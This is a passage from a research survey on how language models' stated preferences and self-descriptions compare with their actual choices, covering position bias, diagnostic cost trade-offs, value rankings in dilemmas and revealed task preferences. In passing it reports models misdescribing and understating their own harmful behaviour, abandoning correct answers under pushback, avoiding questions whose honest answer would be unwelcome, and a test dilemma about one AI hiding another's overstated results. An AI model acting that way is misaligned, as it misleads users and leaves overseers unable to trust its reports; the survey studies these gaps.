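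Models that judge text show a similar sensitivity to order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to choose one summary, reversing the order changed 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that position matters most when the candidates are close in quality.

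When Buchanan and Foster had four open models explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position effect grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. For Qwen 3 8B, it went from 0.30 logits in favour of the first option to 1.14 against it.

The independence test adds a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others, so it should have little effect on the choice between them. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds between the original two by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's 0.920 to a factor of about 1.2. But the test favours less decisive models, which have a lower κ. If the third portfolio disturbed every model's valuations by the same amount, the odds would change less for these models. The three models with the lowest κ have three of the four best scores, so Llama's good result may be due more to the weakness of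 its preferences than to their stability.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on sorting bank customers' queries by topic. Every added option changed the odds, but the top choice changed in only 5% to 6% of cases, or 15% when the new option was nearly a copy of an existing one. In contested cases, the top choice changed 14% to 16% of the time, or 31% with a near-copy. The new option mostly took probability from whichever answer it resembled.

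### Training in a risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of their choosing. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the log-odds that the target β implies, then adjusted the model to bring its logit gap closer to that value. On pairs outside the training data, a model with a target of 0.0001 (almost indifferent to risk) had an estimated β of 0.000087, and a model with a target of 0.0045 had an estimated β of 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the targets are roughly four of their reported standard errors away from the estimates, though for practical purposes the misses are tiny.

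Training on the logit gaps alone left the models sensitive to the added portfolio, with independence scores of 0.355 and 0.587. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for favouring a letter and for changing the odds when a worse option appears, and the scores rose to 0.948 and 0.800. At least in this narrow task, fine-tuning can reduce sensitivity to presentation while keeping the exchange rate where the researchers want it. Buchanan and Foster did not ask any of the models, trained or untrained, to describe its attitude to risk.

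### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Yamin and colleagues directly compare stated and estimated trade-offs in four diagnostic tasks, which cover structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. In one conversation, the model reads a description of a patient and gives the probability that the patient has the condition. In another, it reads the same description and is asked whether it can make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. If it answers "No" to the first question, the researchers record that it deferred.

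They need the probability because a diagnosis alone is ambiguous. A model that declares a patient ill might think illness likely, or it might think illness unlikely but be very averse to missing it. With the probability p in hand, each action has an expected cost:

- Diagnosing illness costs (1 − p) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false positive.
- Ruling illness out costs p × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a false negative.
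- Deferring costs c_defer, whatever the truth turns out to be.

Suppose that the penalty is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for a deferral. The action with the lowest expected penalty is to rule illness out when its probability is below 12.5%, to diagnose it when the probability is above 50%, and to defer in between. A researcher who sees only the choices can infer from the lower cut-off that the penalty for deferring is an eighth of the penalty for a false negative, and from the upper one that it is half the penalty for a false positive. The penalty for a false negative must therefore be four times the penalty for a false positive.

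Real choices do not switch cleanly at a cut-off, so Yamin and colleagues use a softmax over the expected costs and find the cost ratios that make the observed decisions most probable. Small errors in the stated probabilities have little effect on these ratios: noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical ratio by at most 2.5%.

To measure coherence, they counted how often the model chose the action with the lowest expected cost, given its stated probability and its fitted costs. They repeated the count with the costs the model stated, either for the condition in general or for a particular patient. They also reran the decisions with a probability included in the prompt, either the model's own earlier estimate or a reference value calculated from data.

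| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, for the patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability shown | Fitted costs, reference probability shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

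The fitted costs describe between 61.3% and 82.2% of decisions when the prompt shows no probability. Some of this fit is easy to achieve, because in some tasks the models deferred almost every time. A very low cost of deferral would explain that behaviour, but so would the rule "always defer", and Yamin and colleagues do not report how well that rule would fit the decisions. A model that has learned not to diagnose people may also answer "No" to the question "can you make a decision?", however it weighs the costs.

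### Stated costs and decisions

Overall, the stated costs match far fewer decisions than the fitted costs do. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, they match less than the third that picking among the three actions at random would. On diabetes, its stated costs matched none of its decisions, while the fitted costs matched 98.6%. A plausible reason is that the model almost always deferred but stated costs under which deferring is never worthwhile. Such costs are easy to state. For example, if a false negative costs 4 and a false positive costs 1, deferring never has the lowest expected cost once it costs more than 0.8.

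When asked how much worse a false negative is than a false positive, all the models gave a higher ratio than their decisions implied. Showing them the patient first did not reliably help. It brought Llama's answer closer to the ratio its decisions implied but moved DeepSeek-R1's further away.

On infant crying, though, Llama's general stated costs matched 66.0% of its decisions, while the fitted costs matched only 60.3%. GPT-5 with high reasoning also did slightly better with its stated costs on that task. Fitted costs can match fewer decisions because the fitting procedure maximises the probability of the decisions, not the number of matches.

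A more basic problem with treating these answers as failed self-reports is that the prompt asks "What do you think the relative costs should be". Yamin and colleagues describe the answers as the costs that models say they are using. But a doctor could say that missing a heart condition should count ten times as much as a false alarm, admit to being less careful than that in practice, and be right about both. The experiment shows that the costs models endorse are a poor guide to their decisions, but not how well models would answer if asked what their decisions had been based on.

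Telling a model which costs to use only partly worked. The implied ratios usually moved towards the target, but some stopped short, some overshot and a minority moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to get close to the target, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

Yamin and colleagues then tested whether the fitted costs could predict how much a prompt would improve decisions. They calculated how much a model's losses would fall if it adopted the supplied costs perfectly and kept its probabilities unchanged. The predicted improvement correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they replaced the supplied costs with costs fitted to the decisions made after prompting. This second calculation uses the decisions whose results it predicts, so it is not a forecast, but it suggests that most of the error in the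 first predictions came from models adopting costs other than those supplied.

Supplying the reference probabilities had a less predictable effect. Predicted improvements that assumed this corrected only the models' beliefs correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers let the penalties change as well. With a probability in the prompt, the models acted as if deferring carried a larger penalty, even when the probability was the model's own estimate.

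### Whether presentation refutes a preference or limits it

A preference between two portfolios should depend on the portfolios. If a letter, a useless third option or a change of wording alters the choice, a sceptic can say that the researcher has measured a reaction to the prompt rather than a preference. The strongest support for this objection comes from Buchanan and Foster's check on wording. When they described the same portfolios in two other ways, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 in both. The return it would need in the earlier example drops from 15.2% to 11.6%, and it is no longer the most risk-averse model. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0058 with one alternative wording and to 0.0002 with the other, where it almost ignored risk.

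The opposing view is that presentation only limits how fine a distinction a preference can make. No change of layout made the open models choose a portfolio that was worse on both counts. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that order effects are how models express indifference in a forced choice, which doesn't allow ties. GPT-4o, for example, tends to pick A in both orders when it has no strong opinion. The paper's evidence is that averaging over the two orders makes a utility model fit much better. But averaging would also help if position simply biased close choices, so the result does not show that picking A expresses indifference.

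People are sensitive to irrelevant options too. Adding an option that is clearly worse than X makes people more likely to choose X. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) traces this attraction effect to experiments from 1982 onwards. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that a chooser with fixed attributes can behave this way if it chooses by each option's rank.

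For example, suppose that quality counts for 60% and price for 40%, and that an option gets one point for each rival it beats on an attribute. Y has better quality and X has a better price, so Y wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add Z, which is worse than X on both attributes but cheaper than Y. X beats two rivals on price and one on quality, for a total of 1.4. Y beats two on quality and none on price, for a total of 1.2. The choice switches to X, so a choice can depend on which options are available even when the priorities behind it are fixed. This does not explain the portfolio result, because there the third option was worse than both of the others and would give each the same number of extra points.

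The two readings fit different effects. A bonus for the first position can decide a close choice, but researchers can average it out and recover the same exchange rate, so it limits a preference without refuting it. Rewording the question, or printing a probability, changes the exchange rate itself. In the portfolio task, rewording did not change the direction of the preference. All seven open models had a positive β in all three wordings, though Llama 3.1 8B's was barely above zero in one. It is therefore safer to claim that a model is risk-averse about portfolios than to claim any particular value of β.

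If the same model weighs deferral differently depending on whether the prompt contains the model's own probability estimate, it has no single set of trade-offs to report. A figure that is accurate for one prompt will be wrong for the other.

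## Value rankings in moral dilemmas: how the question changes the gap

Moral trade-offs, unlike medical and financial ones, usually can't be given in numbers. Researchers therefore ask a model for a general ranking of values, such as whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, and compare it with the ranking implied by the model's choices in dilemmas. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared the two rankings for two models and found no positive relation between them. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the comparison to 24 models and found that the gap between the rankings depends heavily on whether a model may decline to choose.

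### How LitmusValues ranks values

Chiu and colleagues' method, LitmusValues, covers sixteen values, including truthfulness, privacy, care, justice and creativity. They condensed these from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how the companies want their models to behave. To write the dilemmas, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand 1,040 yes-or-no questions about AI risk into detailed scenarios, then sampled 3,000. In one, an AI that monitors research discovers that another AI has overstated how well an experimental drug works. Reporting this upholds truthfulness, while staying quiet favours collaboration with the other AI and protects terminally ill children who will die without the drug.

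The method turns choices into a ranking in four steps.

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lists the values that support each of the two actions.
2. The model under test picks an action. This counts as a win for every value behind that action and a loss for every value behind the other.
3. The wins and losses determine an Elo rating for each value. Elo ratings come from chess and use the same S-shaped curve as the logistic choice model, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.
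4. The value with the highest rating gets rank 1 and the value with the lowest gets rank 16.

For the stated ranking, the model chooses between two values identified only by name. The question has five wordings, one of which is "Which is more important to uphold", followed by the pair. Sixteen values form 240 ordered pairs, so the five wordings produce 1,200 questions.

Chiu and colleagues compare the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

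ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. GPT-4o scored −0.115 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.318. Both models put privacy 14th when asked and 1st in the dilemmas, which accounts for about a fifth of the sum of squared differences for each model. With only sixteen values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Nearly a quarter of random pairs of rankings would have a correlation at least as far from zero as Claude's. The results suggest that the stated rankings are uninformative about the models' choices, but not that they are reversed.

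The dilemma ranking has its own problems. Freedman and Toni knew how much safer one drug was than another, but nobody measures how much privacy is at stake in a dilemma. A person who ranks truthfulness above privacy could still refuse to publish a patient's file to correct a minor error. If the dilemmas tend to set serious breaches of privacy against modest benefits, privacy will rank at the top even if it is given only ordinary weight. A value can also rank high because it often appears alongside the values that decide the choice, since every value listed for the chosen action is credited.

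The ranking also depends on who is affected. Across ten models, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher on average when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AI systems, while truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. If a model is asked for one general ranking, its answer cannot match both orders.

Chiu and colleagues argue that choices are the more reliable guide because they are more consistent. Claude's choices in the dilemmas had an agreement score of 0.762 out of 1 across five contexts, while its stated preferences scored 0.550 across the five wordings. GPT-4o's scores were closer, at 0.692 and 0.629. But the wordings don't all mean the same thing. "Which should take precedence" is about a norm, while "In practice, do you act in favor of" is about conduct, so a model could reasonably answer them differently.

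### Letting the model decline to choose

Mahajan and colleagues used the same values and dilemmas but added two possible answers, "equal" and "depends". They tested three combinations at temperature zero, so a forced choice looks the same whether the model's preference is slight or strong.

| Stated preferences | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings | Its correlation with capability, 16 models |
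|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

In the second condition, the rankings matched more closely in more capable models, although the relationship was less clear when measured by Pearson correlation (r = 0.42, p = 0.11).

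The models often gave neutral answers. When comparing values in the abstract, even the most decisive model was neutral 48.2% of the time, and at least one model never chose between the values. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly picked an action, while the Mistral 3 8B variants almost never did. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings because they would produce too many ties. They also excluded from the comparison any model that was neutral more than 99% of the time.

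### Why dropping neutral answers changes the correlation

Suppose a model's forced choices in dilemmas rank four values in the order truthfulness, privacy, care, creativity. Researchers then ask it to compare each of the six pairs in the abstract, using ten wordings. It has a clear preference with two of the wordings, always matching the dilemma ranking, and no preference with the other eight. If forced to choose with those eight, it picks the value with the friendlier-sounding name, which produces the ranking care, truthfulness, creativity, privacy.

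| Value | Rank in dilemmas | Forced comparisons won | Stated rank, forced | Clear comparisons won | Stated rank, neutral answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 22 of 30 | 2 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Privacy | 2 | 4 of 30 | 4 | 4 of 6 | 2 |
| Care | 3 | 26 of 30 | 1 | 2 of 6 | 3 |
| Creativity | 4 | 8 of 30 | 3 | 0 of 6 | 4 |

With forced answers, the differences in rank are 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. Dropping the neutral answers makes the rankings match, so ρ = 1. The model has the same priorities in both cases, but its preference for certain words obscures them in the forced answers.

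Now suppose the model may also answer "depends" in the dilemmas. It might then choose an action only when the circumstances make one obviously right, and those choices need not reflect its usual ranking. Suppose it chooses in only three dilemmas. In two of them, breaking a trivial confidence would save a life, so care beats privacy. In the third, a novelist asks for a made-up story, so creativity beats truthfulness. Ranked by share of wins, care and creativity tie for first place, and privacy and truthfulness tie for last. The correlation with the stated ranking falls from 1 to about −0.9.

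Mahajan and colleagues attribute the collapse in the third condition to the high rate of neutral answers, which leaves too few choices for a stable ranking. A shortage of data would scatter the correlations around zero. If the remaining cases are also unusual, as in this example, the correlations could fall below zero.

The second condition is therefore better evidence that models have some general priorities than that they describe themselves well. Its higher correlations come from ignoring about half or more of each model's answers. All the new questions also mention a conflict or trade-off between the two values, which none of Chiu and colleagues' wordings do. If the forced-choice baseline kept the original wordings, some of the improvement could come from asking questions closer to the dilemmas.

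### Telling a model its own ranking

Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether models could follow the rankings they stated. They put each model's own stated ranking, from the version with neutral answers, into its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation). They told the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose the action whose value ranked higher, then ran the dilemmas again.

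Repeating the ranking lowered the correlation for many models, and did so consistently for the Claude models. A few models, including Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly. The correlation should have changed little if the ranking described how the model already chose, and should have risen if it described an ideal that the model could follow on request.

Part of the problem may be the scoring. The prompt tells the model to consider only the top value on each side, but LitmusValues credits every value on the winning side. If a model lists privacy first and creativity last, and both support the same action, following the prompt gives creativity a win. Even a model that follows the prompt perfectly might therefore not reproduce its own list.

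The length of the list probably matters too. Liu and colleagues tried a similar prompt in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025). Mahajan and colleagues report that it improved alignment by about 23% with three values, but only about 4% with six. Three values form 3 pairs that can conflict, six form 15, and sixteen form 120.

Models follow simpler instructions about values more reliably. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had ten models argue for one side of a conflict, for example as a security official or a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value more strongly than usual when its role favoured that value and less strongly when its role opposed it. The failure with sixteen values therefore does not show that models are generally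 unable to act on a stated priority.

### What a neutral answer means

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that forced choices record clear and undecided judgements in the same way. They also don't show whether a person is undecided because both options matter a great deal or because neither does.

A third possibility, for a language model, is that it has learned to avoid the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) revisited a finding from *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. When GPT-4o compared lives from eleven countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

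Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is largely a product of the forced format. But a model trained to treat people equally would also choose "No preference" if it had a slight lean, since that is plainly the acceptable answer. The experiment can't distinguish a model that is indifferent from one that has a lean it doesn't endorse. It does show that any lean is too weak or too unacceptable for the model to express when it can choose "No preference" instead.

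Gu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It gave neutral answers to about 84% of their general questions, even though the prompts offered only two options, but it chose between the options in concrete scenarios. They suspect that its training led it to avoid committing to explicit principles, and they left it out of their main comparison because they could not determine its stated preferences. Excluding such models makes sense statistically, but the reported gaps therefore cover only models that name a principle when asked.

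Some preferences persist when a model can abstain. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) asked thirteen models to choose between conflicting information from different kinds of sources. When the experiment added the answer "Can't be answered", eleven models still ranked the sources in the same order. A forced choice can therefore reveal a real preference, but researchers have to check whether that preference persists when the model has a neutral option.

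Other parts of the format besides neutral options can also change models' answers. In Khan and colleagues' survey questions, reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the text, often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between the average answers of people in different countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). Models also rated pairs of job applicants' cover letters differently when they had to give their reasons first.

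### How large the gap is

Gu and colleagues directly measured the gap between how often a model endorses a principle and how often it follows that principle in specific scenarios. To measure endorsement, they wrote 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases. The gap averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, a model that always endorsed a principle but followed it in 63% of scenarios would have a gap of 0.37.

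Some of these deviations are not contradictions. In response to the general question, GPT accepted sacrificing one life to save five. It would make a car swerve into one person to save five, but not into two people. The second choice counts as a deviation, although the general question was not about sacrificing two people.

Another general question is whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. In the scenarios, the model has to choose as "Peter" or "Kate". GPT picked the more attractive partner for Peter and the richer one for Kate, then justified Kate's choice by compatibility. Gender seems to have influenced the choice, but the explanation didn't mention it. However, the general question was about what people do, so GPT's answer to it didn't state its own preference. Nottingham, a co-author of *Mind the Gap*, also objects to giving the model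 a human identity in this test.

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) used a larger set of questions, combining 56 values with 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or politics in Germany. They asked each model whether it agreed with a value in a given setting, then had it choose between an action that expresses the value and one that rejects it. They describe the gap as substantial, with alignment scores of 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yet the statement and the action disagreed in only 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model.

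The two results fit together because the alignment score, called F1, ignores cases where the model agrees with a value and acts on it:

F1 = 2 × (cases where both reject the value) / (2 × (cases where both reject the value) + mismatches)

Models accept most values, so the score depends on a minority of cases. Together, the F1 scores and mismatch counts give a rough estimate of how often the model rejected the value in each task. The mismatches can then be compared with two simple baselines, which Shen and colleagues do not report.

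| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.564 | 0.179 |
| Actual mismatches | 15.5% | 19.2% |
| Expected mismatches if statements and actions were unrelated | about 29% | about 22% |
| Errors from predicting that the model always acts on the value | about 16% | about 3% |

GPT-4o-mini's statements are clearly related to its actions, since the two mismatch about half as often as they would by chance. But predicting that it always acts on the value would be about as accurate as predicting from its statements. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, always predicting that it acts on the value would be far more accurate than using its statements, because it often says it rejects a value and then chooses the action that expresses it.

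### A false description or a different question

These gaps may mean that models misdescribe themselves. But the general question and the dilemma may also be about different things, so the answers could differ without either being false. The work of Mahajan and colleagues fits the second reading, because they asked models which value should take priority or which response is preferable, not what the model would do. Like the costs that models stated for wrong diagnoses, these rankings are stated preferences but not self-reports.

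Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that the two questions differ. They compared models' answers to a standard questionnaire on human values with responses to concrete conflicts. Benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) and tradition gained relative priority in all ten models, while conformity and power lost it in nine. Across the ten values, an average of 7.8 models moved in the majority direction, compared with about 6.2 expected if the direction were random. Random errors in self-description would not produce such a consistent pattern, though models trained on similar text could share the same misconceptions.

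*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu) found that how researchers measure an attribute can also create a gap. The paper compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of chatbot responses. It measured each attribute in three ways, and the link between priorities and ratings was different each time. The figures below are averages over seven attributes from a model that includes all three measures. They show how many more rating points (on a 100-point scale) a one-standard-deviation increase in the attribute added for each one-standard-deviation increase in its stated priority.

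| How the study measured the attribute | Strength of the link |
|---|---|
| A single text feature chosen to represent it | 0.00 |
| A mix of text features weighted to predict how people perceive it | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

The third measure suggests that people partly know what they value, and that counting caution phrases, for example, is a poor way to measure whether a response seems safe. A researcher with only the first measure might conclude that people don't know what they value. Perceptions of different attributes overlap a lot, so the third result could have reflected general quality. But the link was still 0.29 after Chen, Zheng and Zhu removed the shared part, and it disappeared when they paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

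More concrete statements also better predicted how people weighed concrete features such as length. People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave less weight to length in others, but their relative priorities among the seven abstract attributes did not predict this weight. LitmusValues may have a similar problem, because "privacy" in a general question may not mean the same thing as the "privacy" label that Claude 3.5 Sonnet attached to an action.

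The best evidence that models misdescribe themselves comes from questions about their own behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about language model behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five stable traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended responses from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of the responses on those traits.

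The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait, so unreliable ratings don't fully explain the low average. People rated guardedness the most consistently, yet its correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but its confidence interval also included zero.

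These correlations compare models with one another, while LitmusValues compares values within a single model. A model might describe its own habits sensibly but use the five-point scale differently from other models. Question format matters here too, because scenario-based items ranked the models in a different order from direct questions about the same behaviour. Contreras acknowledges that a questionnaire may put models into a "survey-taking" persona.

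In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) avoid the first problem by testing whether each model can predict how its own behaviour varies between situations. In one of their nine evaluations, they ask the model how often it would abandon a correct answer in each academic subject if a user pushed back, then measure how often it does. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted 0% for every subject. Across all the evaluations and twelve model settings, predictions from a description of the situation had an average correlation of 0.04 with actual behaviour. The models also understated their harmful behaviour, by 42 percentage points in one evaluation of misuse under pressure.

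The models were asked for the same rates that the researchers measured, so these errors are hard to explain as answers to a different question. They are better evidence that models misdescribe their own behaviour than the gap in value rankings is, because that gap could arise even if a model knew its own habits perfectly. Vague descriptions explain some of the failure but not most of it, since the correlation rose only to 0.24 when Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the exact questions used to measure their behaviour.

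## Tasks that models choose and then have to do

Nothing depended on the model's answers in the choices described so far, so a sceptic can treat them as further statements of what the model would prefer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the trolley problems of Gu and colleagues, which they regard as hypothetical rather than real choices. In their own experiments, they offered 20 models two tasks at a time. The model named its choice on the first line and then had to start work on that task.

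Economists run similar experiments with people, who have a reason to choose honestly because they must live with the result. It is unclear whether this reasoning applies to language models, because a person who picks the longer job spends more time working, but nobody knows whether producing more text has any downside for a model. Requiring a model to do the task it chooses might still lead it to interpret the prompt as a request for a decision rather than an opinion. Wang and colleagues did not test the same pairs without this requirement, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

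### From choices to ratings

To turn choices into ratings, Wang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model. It is the logistic choice model with a single score for each option in place of separate weights for its attributes. On the Elo scale, the probability of choosing the first option is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂ + α)/400))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the ratings of the first and second options, and α is the model's bias towards whichever option comes first. If α is zero and the first option is rated 310 points higher, the odds that the model picks it are 10^(310/400), or about 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%. Doubling the gap to 620 points squares the odds, to about 35 to 1.

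Only differences between ratings matter. The model tends to choose the other tasks offered over one rated −200, but it wouldn't necessarily refuse that task or do it badly.

### Dull lists, questions and jobs

In the first experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, with twice as many items in the long version. Three tasks were dull (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Because a model might pick the shorter list just to write less, Wang and colleagues measured how much more often it picked the shorter list for dull tasks than for creative tasks with a similar length of output. They call this difference tedium aversion.

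More capable models were more averse to tedium. The correlation between tedium aversion and a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation could be chance in so small a group (p = 0.10). The models may be avoiding errors rather than boredom. The dull tasks all have checkable answers and the creative ones don't, so a model that avoided errors would also prefer short lists of dull items, where each extra Roman numeral is another chance to make a mistake.

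The second experiment used 180 real questions from Quora, in nine categories, and 20 invented ones. For the invented questions, Wang and colleagues let the models write on any topic, then had Llama 3.3 70B write questions that would elicit similar texts. For example, a piece on the hidden complexity of fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special. Each model compared 900 pairs of questions and answered the ones it chose.

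Nearly every model rated the invented questions highest, which Wang and colleagues call leisure seeking. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next. All 20 models gave strongly negative ratings to requests for recommendations and for ethical judgements. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite category was typically over 600 points, and a 600-point gap means the model would choose the favourite about 97% of the time. Models therefore prefer questions whose answers resemble what they write unprompted, which is mostly reflective. Llama labelled 336 of 400 free essays "contemplative". However, some of the preference could be for the wording, because people wrote the 180 real questions and a language model wrote the 20 invented ones, although it was told to imitate Quora's casual style.

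The third experiment used tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. Each model compared 720 pairs of tasks from nine sectors. Professional, scientific and technical services had the highest rating, while real estate, retail and finance had negative ratings. Models agreed with one another less about sectors than about question categories, with a median rank correlation between two models of 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for question categories.

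The requirement to do the chosen task was also weaker here. Wang and colleagues cut the work off after 300 tokens. They did not tell the models about this limit, but they did state in the prompt that some tasks came with files that would be available only "at the time of completion". A model could infer that the real work would come later, if at all.

### What makes a question attractive

A category such as "ethical judgement" combines many attributes. To separate them, Wang and colleagues used 514 questions labelled on 15 features, such as how well written the question is and how much expertise it needs. They estimated how much each feature adds to a question's rating when the other features are held constant. These estimates are attribute weights, like the weights for efficacy and safety in the drug example, but measured in Elo points.

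The table gives the largest of the weights they report as averages across models. The third column converts each weight into the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise identical question without it. The last column shows how much the models that labelled the questions agreed, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Feature of the question | Weight | Chance of being chosen | Agreement on the label |
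|---|---|---|---|
| It is obscene | −463 | 7% | 0.82 |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% | 0.57 |
| A good answer could help a lot | +204 | 76% | 0.42 |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% | 0.57 |

Models also favoured questions that were well written, came from sophisticated askers or had a distressed tone. They slightly avoided questions tied to one culture. The weight for obscenity is the largest but is based on few cases, since 94% of the obscenity labels were "none".

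These weights can pull in opposite directions. Suppose somebody asks whether their novel is ready for a publisher. A good answer could help them a lot, but an honest one would be unwelcome. If the alternative is low on both features and otherwise matches the novel question, usefulness contributes +204 and the unwelcome truth contributes −310. The total is −106, so the model picks the novel question about 35% of the time. It usually picks the alternative because the honest answer about the novel would be unwelcome. If the model explained that choice by saying it could be more useful there, the explanation would be wrong, because usefulness counted in favour of the novel question.

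Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". They say older models flattered their users, while current ones avoid questions that call for an unflattering answer. The weight is evidence that models avoid these questions but little evidence of why, because questions with unwelcome answers may share some other property that none of the 15 features captures. Wang and colleagues also don't test whether the models that avoid these questions most are less honest when they have to answer one.

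Another difficulty is that, although all 20 models labelled the questions, the main analysis estimates each model's weights from its own labels. This is partly reasonable, because a model can only respond to a feature that it detects. But if something else about a question makes a model less inclined to choose it, the same thing could lead the model to label it as a question where it can't help much or where the truth would hurt. The weight would then partly measure how well two of the model's own judgements agree.

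As a check, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the most common label from all 20 models. The main pattern held, but the two sets of weights correlated at only 0.64 and differed most for obscenity and unwelcome truths. They take this as evidence that a model avoids questions it considers uncomfortable even when other models disagree. But circular labelling would produce the same result, so the direction of these weights is better established than their size.

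### Position, strength and coherence

Many of the models also favoured either the first or the second option because of its position. Wang and colleagues estimated this bias together with the ratings and corrected the ratings for it. In the table, a positive number means a bias towards the first option.

| Model | Position bias, questions | Position bias, jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +483 | +964 |
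| Mistral Large | −244 | +716 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −263 | −639 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −284 | +196 |
| GPT 5.4 | −62 | −78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −64 | +16 |

A bias of 964 points means odds of 257 to 1. If Llama preferred one job by 310 points but saw it second, it would still pick the other job about 98% of the time. The direction of the bias can also change with the type of choice. Mistral Large and Sonnet 4.6 tended to pick whichever question they saw second, but whichever job they saw first.

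Wang and colleagues found smaller average biases in models that reason before answering (94 points for questions and 101 for jobs) than in the rest (230 and 417). The smaller biases may not be due to reasoning, because the two groups also differ in capability. In their portfolio experiment, Buchanan and Foster compared each model with itself and found that reasoning made the position effect larger.

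*Utility Engineering* found that stated preferences become stronger and more coherent as models become more capable. Wang and colleagues report the same trend for tasks that models have to start. They measure incoherence by counting cycles, in which a model picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. On the Quora questions, more capable models tended to have a lower rate of cycles (r = −0.67) and stronger preferences on average (r = 0.51).

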